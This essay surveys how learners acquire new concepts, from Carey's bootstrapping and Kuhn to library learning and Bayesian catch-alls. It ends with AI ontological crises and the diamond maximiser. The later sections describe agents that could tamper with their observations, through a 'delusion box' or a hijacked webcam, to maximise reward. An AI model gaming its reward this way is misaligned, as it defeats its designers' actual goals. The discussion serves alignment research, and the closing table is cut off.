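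We now add a fifth command, "lap", defined as those eight commands. The same route becomes nine commands: lap, forward, lap, forward, lap, forward, lap, forward, lap. There are $5^9$ sequences of nine commands, or about two million, and the computer can try them all in two thousandths of a second. It can now easily find a route that was too long to find by trying every sequence of the original commands, although "lap" doesn't let the robot drive anywhere new.

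The new command makes routes without laps harder to find. A 44-command route of this kind is now one of $5^{44}$ sequences, so finding it takes about 18,000 times as long as before. A learner therefore has to choose good new primitives before it knows which routes it will need.

Rule and Piantadosi's second point, about *conceptual structure*, is that the concept "paint" may consist of simpler computations even if nobody can define it in terms of other concepts. Similarly, a letter on a computer screen contains no smaller letters, but the computer stores it as a string of bits. Failed definitions therefore don't prove that a concept has no parts. This undermines the third step of Fodor's original argument, though it leaves open what the parts are. Rule and Piantadosi acknowledge that it doesn't affect his revised version, which drops that step.

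Against the revised version they offer a third point, that *possessing* a concept is a matter of degree. Let $T(c)$ be the number of bits needed to specify a concept $c$, and $R(c)$ the number that a particular learner still has to get from elsewhere before it can use $c$. The degree of possession is

$$T(c) - R(c)$$

They illustrate this with word processors. The text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits of information, and someone typing it on an ordinary keyboard has to supply all of them. If a program has one unlabelled button for each of the book's nineteen chapters, the user has to supply only the order of the buttons, which takes about 57 bits. Both programs can produce the same texts, but the second already contains nearly all the information in *The Hobbit*.

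The measure can also be negative. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that people are biased towards Newton's picture of space and time, and so need more information to learn relativity or quantum mechanics than it takes to specify the theory. They don't measure this for any theory, but the suggestion fits Saccheri's case. He knew his theorems well, but would have had to stop regarding them as absurd to accept non-Euclidean geometry.

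However, counting bits leaves out the work of finding a concept. A little over a hundred random examples usually contain enough information to determine which of a hundred bits a parity function depends on, but gradient descent may fail to find the function no matter how many examples it gets. The measure suits mathematics even less. Lambert needed no new observations, because the consistency of his geometry relative to Euclid's already followed logically from things he knew. Rule and Piantadosi count memory and imagination as possible sources of information, but this gives no way to calculate how much more work Lambert would have needed to find Beltrami's model.

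### Learning the words before the meanings

The psychologist Susan Carey thinks that learners can acquire primitives that their earlier concepts could not define. She calls the process *Quinian bootstrapping*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine (Carey 2011, *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*). Learners first pick up a set of symbols and the relations between them, with little idea of what the symbols mean. They then give these placeholders meaning by matching them, step by step, with things they already understand.

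Her main example is counting. Infants can keep track of up to three or four individual objects, and they can compare larger groups approximately. Toddlers also learn words like "a" and "some". None of these abilities lets them represent exactly ten. Shortly after their second birthday, American middle-class children learn to recite "one, two, three, four", but at first the list means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They work out what "one" means, then "two" some seven to nine months later, then "three" and "four". Finally they notice that, among these words, each word means one more object than the word before it. They conclude that the same holds for the rest of the list, which gives "seven" an exact meaning. The process takes a year and a half to two years.

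The philosopher Georges Rey objected that these children must have had the number concepts all along, and that bootstrapping only brings those concepts into use. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, replied that in this sense everyone is born with every concept they will ever use, which nobody would deny but which explains nothing. She conceded, though, that logic can define the whole numbers, and that nobody knows whether small children have enough logic to do it. A 2012 computer model by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues learned the number words up to ten only by combining concepts it started with, after considering more than 11,000 hypotheses. Carey objects that the model began with a full set of logical tools, and that there is no evidence toddlers have them. Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, also doubts Carey's account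 of number.

Fractions show why the two sides may be answering different questions. Carey (2004) notes that "number" once covered only the positive integers, and that children start with a similar idea. She argues that such a child can't represent one-half as a number, and reports that half of the college-bound students who take the SAT don't understand fractions. Yet a mathematician can define fractions using only pairs of whole numbers and multiplication. The fractions $a/b$ and $c/d$ are equal when $a \times d = b \times c$, so 1/2 equals 3/6 because 1 × 6 = 2 × 3. The new concept therefore takes years to learn even though it can be defined in the old arithmetic. Carey's evidence strongly supports the claim that such changes are hard, but it is much weaker support for the claim that they increase expressive power in Fodor's sense.

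Critics also argue that the matching step is circular, because the child seems to need to understand the relation it is trying to learn before it can map the list of words onto sizes of groups. *Refining the role of analogy in Quinean bootstrapping* (2026) answers that an analogy can suggest a structure before anyone understands it. In one experiment, researchers taught young children to call objects of decreasing size "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby". The labels helped the children match objects by relative size even when other similarities were misleading. This makes it plausible that a learner can line up two structures without fully grasping either, but it doesn't explain why children settle on the right alignment among the many possible.

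Quantum mechanics fits Carey's description best of the three historical cases, because Heisenberg's arrays were placeholders that physicists interpreted only later. Lambert's "imaginary sphere" was a placeholder too. Turing's work fits least well, since "procedure" already had a meaning before he defined it.

### How scientists built their concepts

Carey finds the same process in the work of Johannes Kepler. Kepler suspected that the Sun somehow moved the planets, so he coined the name *vis motrix* ("moving force") for whatever did it. He then spent years filling in its properties by comparing it with light and magnetism. The concept became an ancestor of Newton's gravity, but Kepler wanted a cause for the planets' motion, whereas Newton used gravity to explain only why they don't carry on in a straight line.

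Carey draws here on the philosopher Nancy Nersessian, who treats scientists' notebooks, letters and drafts as data about how they think. Nersessian's best-known case is James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism. In 1861 Maxwell pictured a magnetic field as a medium full of spinning cells. Neighbouring cells that turned the same way would rub against each other, so he put small idle wheels between them, as engineers do with gears, and used their movement to represent electric current. He didn't believe space contained such wheels, but the model led him to equations for electromagnetic waves, and by 1865 he could present them without it.

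Maxwell built his model of the field entirely from familiar mechanical parts, but the concept he ended up with was not mechanical. This case, from Nersessian, suggests that a learner can reach a new primitive through a series of recombinations and then discard the parts. Fodor's second step leaves out this route because it concerns only whether the learner can state the final hypothesis at the start.

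In *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992), the philosopher Paul Thagard drew whole systems of concepts as networks of kinds and parts, before and after episodes such as the replacement of phlogiston by oxygen in eighteenth-century chemistry. Some changes only add a concept. Others move an existing concept to a different branch, as when Copernicus reclassified the Earth as a planet, or change the principle of classification, as when Darwin grouped species by common descent. Thagard's networks are useful for seeing how large a change was, while Nersessian's records show more about how someone made it.

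### Kuhn and the lack of a common measure

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that rival scientific frameworks are *incommensurable*. He took the word from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit fits a whole number of times into both. He claimed that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution use the same words with different meanings and disagree about which problems matter, so they have no neutral language in which to compare their theories point by point.

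A common reply is that the old theory survives as a limiting case of the new one. Schapiro and colleagues give the example of momentum. Newton's formula is $p = mv$, and Einstein's is

$$p = \frac{mv}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. For a car on a motorway, the two differ by about five parts in a million billion. At 90% of the speed of light, Einstein's value is 2.3 times Newton's. Hyperbolic geometry similarly approaches Euclid's for small triangles.

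Kuhn replied that the formula that emerges at low speeds looks like Newton's, but its $m$ still stands for Einstein's mass, which can turn into energy, while Newton's can't. He was right that agreement in numbers doesn't guarantee agreement in meaning, but the numerical agreement is enough to explain why engineers could keep their old calculations. Limiting cases also show only that the new theory can recover the old results, whereas Fodor asked whether the old concepts could express the new theory.

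Carey defends a milder version of Kuhn's claim, in which the mismatch is always local. Seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence had a single concept, "degree of heat", that combined what physicists now call heat and temperature. She holds that no modern term translates it, because it makes no sense to anyone who separates the two. Yet historians can learn to use it with some explanation and practice, so a concept can be learned even if it can't be translated.

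Hyperbolic geometry is a poor example of incommensurability, since Beltrami's model translates its statements into Euclidean ones. The theory of computation also kept nearly everything people had believed about procedures. Kuhn's description of incommensurability suits quantum mechanics better, because physicists still disagree about whether it makes sense to ask where an unobserved electron is. Even there, Schrödinger and his critics in Göttingen accepted the same measurements of hydrogen's spectrum, which gave them a common test for their theories.

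### What three successes can prove

The three cases show that people can fail for centuries to reach an idea that their language can define. One case would be enough to show this, but the cases are much weaker evidence about how often it happens or what a future learner will need.

One problem is that the choice of examples almost guarantees definability. Modern mathematicians expect every concept they use to have a definition in set theory, so the concepts from any revolution that ended up in their textbooks will pass the test. The concepts of heat and temperature, or of life and death as children understand them, might not. The cases are also less independent than they look, since Gauss, Riemann, Hilbert and Born all worked at the University of Göttingen and inherited much of the same mathematics.

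The omission of failed concepts matters more. Phlogiston was a new primitive that helped chemists explain burning briefly, and they later abandoned it. In 1924, a year before Heisenberg's breakthrough, Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that atoms conserve energy only on average. Their proposal was as bold as Heisenberg's work, and experiments refuted it within about a year. Anyone who studied only the successes might conclude that physicists in trouble should give up a basic assumption. A complete list of failures would show how often that fails, but nobody has compiled one.

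Computer reconstructions of famous discoveries have the same weakness. *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (Aguilar and Aguirre, 2025) turns Einstein's route to the relativity of time into formal rules that a program can follow. One rule swaps an assumption with a conclusion. Newton's physics assumes that time is the same for everyone, which implies that observers in relative motion should measure different speeds for the same light. Einstein instead assumed that everyone measures the same speed, and concluded that time differs between observers. The reconstruction shows that his reasoning could have consisted of definite steps. But Aguilar and Aguirre took the rules from reasoning that had succeeded, so their work doesn't estimate how many useless concepts the same rules would produce for a learner that didn't know the right concept in advance.

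## Ways a learner can enlarge its hypothesis space

Bayes' rule can't add a hypothesis, so a learner needs some other way to do it. The learner has to notice that its present hypotheses are inadequate, propose a new one, and decide how probable the new one is, preferably without losing what it has already learned. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have mostly worked on these steps separately.

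### Noticing that something is missing

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, imagine a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. She initially considers the two kinds of kitchen equally likely. She tests five dishes, and all five tests are positive. Five positives have a one in ten billion chance in a careful kitchen and a one in 3,125 chance in a careless one, so by Bayes' rule she now considers a careless kitchen over three million times as likely as a careful one. But five positives would be strange even in a careless kitchen, and she begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive.

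Using Bayes' rule does not prompt that thought, because the rule assumes that the listed hypotheses are the only ones. The statistician George Barnard objected to this in a discussion with fellow statistician Leonard Savage, published in 1962 and excerpted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Probabilities add up to 1 only if the list is complete, and Barnard thought that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data.

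The usual remedy is to reserve some probability for a *catch-all hypothesis*, which states only that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Abner Shimony discussed the idea in 1970. When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, the learner splits it off from the catch-all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which doctors add to the list of possible causes of a patient's symptoms.

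But the catch-all makes no definite predictions. Suppose the inspector gives it a prior of 1% and divides the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen. To update on five positive tests, she needs to know how likely they are if neither of her listed hypotheses is true, but that depends entirely on which unlisted hypothesis is true.

| Chance of five positives under the catch-all | Her confidence in the catch-all afterwards |
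| --- | --- |
| Certain | 98% |
| 1 in 32, as with five coin tosses | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% |

Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore leave both the catch-all's prior and its predictions unspecified. The inspector can still say how much more probable one listed hypothesis is than another, but not how probable either is overall. They accept this limitation in exchange for open-mindedness.

They also say that people typically look for a new hypothesis when they see evidence that every current hypothesis made very improbable, even though less surprising results were possible. In a careless kitchen, there is a 94% chance of at most two positives, so five stand out. The comparison with other possible results matters because any long sequence of observations is improbable. The coin learner in the first section could have noticed its mistake by counting how often neighbouring tosses differed, since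 they differed every time rather than about half the time. But what a learner can notice also depends on its ontology, and this one had no concept of a relation between tosses, so it had no reason to count the differences.

### When good fits disagree

*Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (Olivieri and Hernández, May 2026) proposes looking for a different sign that a theory may be inadequate. A learner may be able to fit the theory well to each range of data separately, yet the fits may contradict each other where the ranges meet.

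Their main example is the addition of speeds. If a train moves at speed $u$ and a passenger walks forward at speed $v$ relative to it, Newton's physics gives the passenger a speed of $u + v$ relative to the ground. Einstein's formula is

$$w = \frac{u + v}{1 + uv/c^2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. In a simplified version of the test, a learner might try to rescue the old rule with an adjustable factor, $w = k(u + v)$. At everyday speeds, the best value of $k$ is 1. When $u$ and $v$ are both 80% of the speed of light, the true result is 97.6%, so the best value is 0.61. Each fit works where the learner made it. But when $u$ and $v$ are both 40% of the speed of light, the first fit predicts 80% and the second 49%, while the true value is 69%. With Einstein's formula, the fits agree.

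Bell's theorem describes a similar failure. Pre-set values can reproduce the quantum predictions for any one of the four combinations of measuring directions, but no single mixture of those values reproduces the predictions for all four.

Olivieri and Hernández turn the idea into a score, where lower is better. The score adds up a candidate theory's errors in each range, the disagreement between its separate fits, any violation of fixed requirements such as a maximum speed, any failure to reproduce the old theory where that theory worked, and a penalty for introducing new concepts. In one of their tests, plain addition scored 3.87, a patched version of it 0.77, and Einstein's formula 0.40.

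Olivieri and Hernández tested the score on 30 cases, five variants of each of six textbook examples. Half of the cases needed a new concept, such as Planck's quantum, and half needed only a correction, such as the one for a pendulum that swings widely. The score picked the intended theory in 27 cases and correctly classified all 30 by whether they needed a new concept. Simply choosing the theory that best fitted the new range of data also picked the intended theory in 27 cases, but misclassified three. Without the agreement test, the score picked the intended theory in 29 cases and misclassified one.

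These differences are too small to show that checking for agreement helps much. The researchers also supplied three to five candidate theories in each case, including the right one. A high score for every available theory might signal a problem, but it wouldn't indicate what the learner should try next.

### Inventing predicates and building libraries

A learner can propose a new concept by naming a pattern that keeps recurring. In *inductive logic programming*, a computer searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. The rules consist of *predicates*, which are words for properties and relations. In 1988 Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine described a program that could add predicates of its own, a step now called *predicate invention*.

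Suppose such a program is given facts about who is whose mother and who is whose father, and has to learn what a grandparent is. With only these two predicates, it needs four rules, one each for a father's father, a father's mother, a mother's father and a mother's mother. It can instead invent a predicate $p$, with one rule making every mother a $p$ and another making every father a $p$. A third rule then defines a grandparent as a $p$ of a $p$. For great-great-grandparents, inventing $p$ reduces the number of rules from sixteen to three. The program isn't given the English word, but people who read its rules recognise $p$ as "parent".

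New predicates can shorten a theory, but they can also let a learner write down in full a theory that it could not have finished writing before. Stephen Kleene proved in 1952 that some theories that need infinitely many axioms in their own vocabulary need only finitely many once they have extra predicates.

In 2025, Yichao Liang and colleagues described VisualPredicator, which lets a simulated robot invent predicates about what it sees and use them in planning. Each predicate is a short program that can query a neural network about an image.

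*Library learning* does for computer programs what predicate invention does for logical rules. The best-known example is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021. DreamCoder starts with a few basic functions and a collection of tasks. It then alternates between searching for programs that solve the tasks, looking for patterns that its solutions share, and training a neural network to guess which functions a new task will need.

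The second activity is where new concepts come from. Suppose the system has found a program that doubles every number in a list $L$:

`if(empty(L), [], join(add(first(L), first(L)), again(rest(L))))`

If the list is empty, the program returns an empty list. Otherwise it doubles the first number and puts the result in front of whatever it gets by running again on the rest of the list. The system has also found a program that subtracts 1 from every number:

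`if(empty(L), [], join(subtract(first(L), 1), again(rest(L))))`

The two differ only in what they do to the first number. To bring this out, the system rewrites `add(first(L), first(L))` as a small function, `x → add(x, x)`, applied to `first(L)`. It can then replace the small function with a blank, $f$, and store what is left under a new name:

`each(f, L) = if(empty(L), [], join(f(first(L)), again(rest(L))))`

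Doubling a list is now `each(x → add(x, x), L)`, and subtracting 1 is `each(x → subtract(x, 1), L)`.

The system decides whether to keep `each` by comparing total lengths. Counting every name and number, the original programs have 13 and 12 symbols, for a total of 25. The new versions have 6 symbols each and the definition of `each` has 11, for a total of 23. With only the doubling program, the total would have risen from 13 to 17, and the system would have rejected the new function. Every further program of this kind saves another six or seven symbols.

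Repeating this step builds concepts on top of other concepts. DreamCoder was given arithmetic, some basic list functions and a set of textbook physics formulas. It first built common vector operations, then used them to build a general template for inverse-square laws, such as the law of gravity.

Like the patrol robot's "lap" command, a library makes programs easier to find without adding expressive power. The system also has to solve some tasks before it has anything to compress, so a learner that can't solve any problems in a new field gets no help from this method.

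Later systems let a language model write the library, but a stored concept is useful only if the system later uses it. In 2025 Ian Berlot-Attwell, Frank Rudzicz and Xujie Si examined LEGO-Prover, which stores small theorems while it works on larger ones. They found no evidence that it directly reused any of the stored theorems. Its advantage over simply asking the language model for proofs also disappeared when both methods used the same amount of computation.

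### Generalising into a new dimension

A library records patterns that a learner has seen several times. Ord (2024) asks in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* what a learner can conclude about a direction in which its examples do not vary. If all the data lie along a line, interpolation estimates values between the known points, extrapolation estimates values further along the line, and *hyperpolation* estimates values off the line.

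Suppose scientists measure the height of the water along a straight line across a pond and find that it follows the formula

$$f(x) = \cos\left(\sqrt{x^2 + 400}\right)$$

What is the height elsewhere on the pond? The simplest guess is that it is the same all the way across, whatever the sideways position $y$. But 400 is $20^2$, and replacing it with $y^2$ gives

$$f(x, y) = \cos\left(\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}\right)$$

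The square root is now the distance from a central point, so the formula describes a circular ripple. The scientists' line passed 20 units from the ripple's centre. At the centre, the ripple formula predicts a height of 1, while copying the measurements sideways predicts 0.41.

Infinitely many other surfaces contain the same curve. Ord prefers the ripple because it is simpler than the slice, without the arbitrary number 400. He thinks hyperpolation is unlikely to succeed when the whole is more complicated than the slice, because too many surfaces of that complexity would fit. Even when the whole is simpler, some ambiguity can remain. If the scientists don't know where their line lies, the centre could be on either side of it. Ord also cites a 2012 psychology experiment by Lucas and colleagues, which found that people can generalise in this way.

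Riemann did something similar when he treated Euclid's geometry as the case of zero curvature. His problem was harder because the 400 appears in the ripple formula, whereas Pythagoras' theorem contains no zero to show where a curvature could go. Similarly, no one before 1925 had a reason to write the classical equation $xp - px = 0$ and wonder whether the zero might be another number.

A learner can also be taught to hyperpolate. A photograph shows a single moment, so predicting what happens next means generalising into the dimension of time. Some image generators do this well, turning a photograph of a train into a film of the train moving forwards. Ord explains that these generators trained on many films, each showing how a first frame continued. This method needs many examples of the extension itself, but the history of science contains only a few conceptual revolutions.

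### Making room for a new hypothesis

Suppose a learner gives hypotheses A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. It then thinks of C, which is incompatible with both, and gives C a probability of 0.1. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the old probabilities should shrink in proportion. Multiplying each by 0.9 gives 0.54 for A and 0.36 for B, so A is still one and a half times as probable as B. The idea is that merely thinking of C gives the learner no reason to change its mind about A compared with B. This procedure reverses Bayes' rule, which removes possibilities and scales up the probabilities of those that remain.

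The rule doesn't determine how much probability C should get. Karni and Vierø (2014) extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine and who consider that chance when making decisions. But the extended theory still doesn't determine how much of that chance a particular new idea deserves. The philosopher John Earman worried in 1992 that if all new theories take their probability from a fixed catch-all, later ones will get smaller and smaller shares.

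Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by not assigning a number to the catch-all. Their learner gives C the prior it would have had if it had been on the list from the start, then applies Bayes' rule to all the old evidence. If the food inspector gives her three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips become 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, without any further tests.

However, this makes it easy to reward hypotheses that merely repeat the data. Suppose a fair coin is tossed twenty times and lands in some irregular order. The learner then hypothesizes that the coin was bound to land in exactly that order and will land heads next. Under this hypothesis the past tosses were certain, while under the fair-coin hypothesis their probability was about one in a million. If the new hypothesis has a prior of 0.1, its posterior probability is more than 99.999%. If the next toss is tails,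 the learner can invent another hypothesis that fits all 21 tosses, and it can do the same after every failed prediction.

*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that because of this weakness, Wenmackers and Romeijn's learner may never settle on the truth, even when the true hypothesis is on its list. As a remedy, the paper proposes that old evidence should not count in favor of new hypotheses. The irregular-order hypothesis would start at its prior, and only future tosses could raise its probability.

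Ignoring data that were known before a hypothesis was proposed seems too strict for science. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory did not explain. Einstein's general relativity gave the right figure in 1915, and physicists reasonably counted this in its favour although the measurements were old. A more attractive option is a prior that penalises long descriptions, as the universal prior does. A hypothesis that fits twenty irregular coin tosses by listing them needs about twenty bits for the list, which reduces its prior by a factor of about a million and cancels the advantage it gains from fitting them. Einstein's equations, by contrast, contained no number that he could have adjusted to fit Mercury.

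### When a new idea changes the old odds

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality, because thinking of a new possibility can change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner, who claimed to be working late, enter their best friend's house. Suppose this person gives a probability of 0.6 to an affair and 0.4 to an innocent friendship. Another friend then points out that the two might be planning a surprise birthday party. That would give two innocent friends a reason to meet in secret, so friendship becomes more probable relative to an affair, although the person has seen nothing new.

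In another example, a learner divides old possibilities more finely. Someone wondering whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy realises for the first time that its language could be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner has simple tastes, which suggests easy language, and they associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before.

A defender of the rule could reply that the person first becomes aware of the new possibility, leaving the old ratios unchanged, and then learns something from it in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because the second step involves no separate piece of evidence. They seem to be right, at least about the birthday party, where the suggestion is hard to separate from its effect on the other explanations.

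They accept that the rule may hold in the settings its advocates had in mind, where the new possibility excludes all the old ones. Karni has since developed a more general version with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in which a discovery can also rule out some of the old possibilities.

The rule therefore suits a learner that adds a rival theory to its list, but it is much less suited to a reconstruction, which changes how the old hypotheses relate to one another. Quantum mechanics, for example, led many physicists to reject the question of which slit the particle went through, rather than just move some probability from "left slit" and "right slit" to a third option.

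### Keeping what was learned

A learner may lose skills that depend on its old picture of the world, as well as its probabilities. In *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge*, Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues measured how useful such skills remain. Their 2024 experiment was inspired by *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's novel about a two-dimensional world whose inhabitants see every object as a line.

A simulated agent was placed on a 10 by 10 grid that contained one of four rectangles, and had to work out which. It saw only a row of five points, each either blocked by the object or clear, so it had to move around and look from several sides to learn the object's shape. It lost 0.1 points for each move or turn. It had one guess, which earned 2,000 points if correct and lost 1,000 if wrong.

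Once the agent had learned a good strategy, the researchers moved it to one of two new worlds. One was a larger flat grid of 12 by 12 squares. The other had a third dimension, so the agent could jump up, look down and see the object's whole outline. For comparison, they also moved an agent whose learned strategy they had randomly scrambled to each world. They ran each version 1,000 times and recorded how much computing time the agent needed to find a good strategy for its new world.

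| New world | Time with old strategy | Time with scrambled strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger flat grid | 8.35 seconds | 73.05 seconds |
| Three dimensions | 6.70 seconds | 6.78 seconds |

The old strategy cut learning time by almost 90% in the larger flat world but made no measurable difference in three dimensions. Ongchoco and colleagues take this pattern as a sign of "epistemically transformative" learning, in which a new kind of experience makes old knowledge useless and the agent has to start again.

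The result probably has more to do with the task than with the extra dimension. Jumping up and looking down solves the problem in a few steps, so the agent no longer needs to walk around anything. If jumping had carried a 1,000-point penalty, the old strategy would presumably have remained valuable. The researchers also supplied the new views and made jumping work, so the agent didn't discover the third dimension itself. It kept much of what it knew, including the list of four possible objects and how its own movements worked.

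Much more of the old knowledge survived the historical revolutions in geometry and physics. Olivieri and Hernández's penalty for failing to reproduce the old theory favours this kind of continuity. When they removed the penalty, correct choices fell from 27 to 26 out of 30, too small a change to prove much. Library learning preserves old knowledge more completely, because every old program still runs and the system can always expand a new function into its original parts.

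The Flatland agent also kept its goal. It had to name the rectangle, and the same four answers were available in every world, so the researchers never had to decide what the goal should mean after the change.

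## What happens to a goal when its concepts are replaced

Outside an experiment like the Flatland one, nobody can guarantee that an agent's goal will still make sense after the agent changes its picture of the world.

AI theorists usually write a goal as a *utility function* $U$, which gives each possible state of the world a number, higher for better. The agent estimates how likely each action $a$ is to lead to each state $s$, and chooses the action with the highest average:

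$$\text{expected utility of } a = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

The states in this sum belong to the agent's model. If the model describes a room as a list of objects, $U$ takes lists of objects as input. If the agent replaces the model, it gets a new set of states, and $U$ has no values for them.

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot models the world as everyday objects with shapes and colours, until a prankster replaces that model with one based on modern particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of everyday objects as input, so the program crashes when the new model supplies particles instead.

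*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term *ontological crisis* for this situation. In one of its examples, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that contains no such atoms, it can no longer score a state. Physicists have a definition of temperature that works in quantum mechanics, so a good translation exists, but the agent's utility function doesn't include that definition or any rule for finding it.

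### Goals about sensory input

An agent's inputs keep the same format when its theories change. A camera delivers the same kind of pixels whether the agent believes in atoms or in quantum fields, so a utility function over pixels never becomes undefined. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter built on the universal prior, also has a goal defined over its inputs, which is to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel.

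But people rarely want an agent to have particular sensations. *Ontology identification problem*, from Arbital, an AI safety website that Eliezer Yudkowsky started, considers an agent that is supposed to make diamonds and gets its utility from seeing them. Instead of making diamonds, it could build a machine that takes over its webcam and shows it pictures of them.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) summarises a more general argument that Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring made the same year. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations to keep its reward at the maximum of 1. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the box exists, and that working without it earns 0.6 on average. Trying to use the box then has an expected reward of at least 0.9. Ignoring it has an expected reward of at most 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64, even if work would earn the full reward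 in a world without the box. The agent therefore chooses the box.

Hibbard proposes that the agent learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model. He compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges their happiness from that belief. Because he cares about the dogs themselves, he has a reason not to fool his own senses. But a designer has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard acknowledges that the description may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. A goal about sensory input wouldn't depend on a model that may change, but the agent could easily cheat by manipulating that input.

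### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* poses the problem of describing a program that, given enormous computing power, would create as much diamond as physically possible. The goal is deliberately simple. People can agree to measure diamond by the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, whereas they disagree about justice or happiness. Any remaining difficulty must therefore come from something other than the complexity of human values.

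Suppose the programmers know chemistry but no nuclear physics. Their AI's model represents each atom as a basic item with a type number and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6. The utility function counts the type-6 items whose lists contain exactly four type-6 items.

The AI then learns that atoms have parts. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no items of type 6, so the count is zero whatever the AI does. A chemist would say at once that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons, and that bonded atoms share electrons. Arbital calls matching the old concept to the new model *utility rebinding*, and gives no general rule for doing it.

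Without rebinding, the AI may act as if it were certain of a theory it considers almost surely false. Suppose it gives nuclear physics a probability of 99.9% and the old theory of basic atoms 0.1%. If nuclear physics is true, the AI counts zero diamonds whatever it does, so only the old theory affects its choices.

Arbital also describes an AI that can consider only universes in which atoms are basic. When this AI sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is that a gigantic computer, built of basic atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It then tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside the computer, and it isn't obvious what that would lead it to do in ours. Giving zero probability to all universes whose atoms have nuclei has the same effect on the AI's behaviour as giving them all the same utility.

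Even the chemist's answer involves a choice. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds, but it is radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The old goal doesn't determine whether a carbon-14 diamond counts, because the old model had no neutrons. Arbital compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. Once people understand that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them, they have to decide which parts matter.

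*Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes writers on this subject for usually picking examples with a fairly obvious solution. The six-protons example is one of these. Armstrong makes a similar distinction in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). A car in a slightly different colour is clearly still a car, but after an extreme change of ontology it may be unclear what to do.

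An AI could face the same problem long before it discovers new physics, if it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes how many current agents use neural networks to learn their own internal states. Their programmers may know exactly what a diamond is without knowing which numbers in the model represent one.

### De Blanc's maps between models

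De Blanc proposed a way to translate a utility function automatically. He considered models with finitely many states. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to walk through an end wall. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so square 4 has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

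De Blanc's translation is a map $\phi$ that gives, for each new state $s$, a probability for each old state $t$. The new utility is the average of the old ones:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(t)$$

He chooses $\phi$ together with a second map, $\psi$, from old states to new ones. The two maps should let each model stand in for the other. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the sensor readings should match too.

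Computer scientists call this kind of equivalence *bisimulation*. In the usual definition, equivalent states must also have equal rewards. De Blanc leaves rewards out because he is trying to translate the old utilities.

To measure how far two sets of predictions differ, he uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(P \,\|\, Q)$, the average extra log loss from predicting with $Q$ when the outcomes follow $P$. The best pair of maps minimises

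$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

Here $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ are tables of what the old and new models predict for action $x$, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ are tables of their sensor readings. A product such as $\psi T_0^x \phi$ is applied from right to left, so $\phi$ translates, $T_0^x$ predicts, and $\psi$ translates back.

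De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept any small change that lowered the total. It got stuck in several different places, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result:

| New square | Old squares it maps to | New utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
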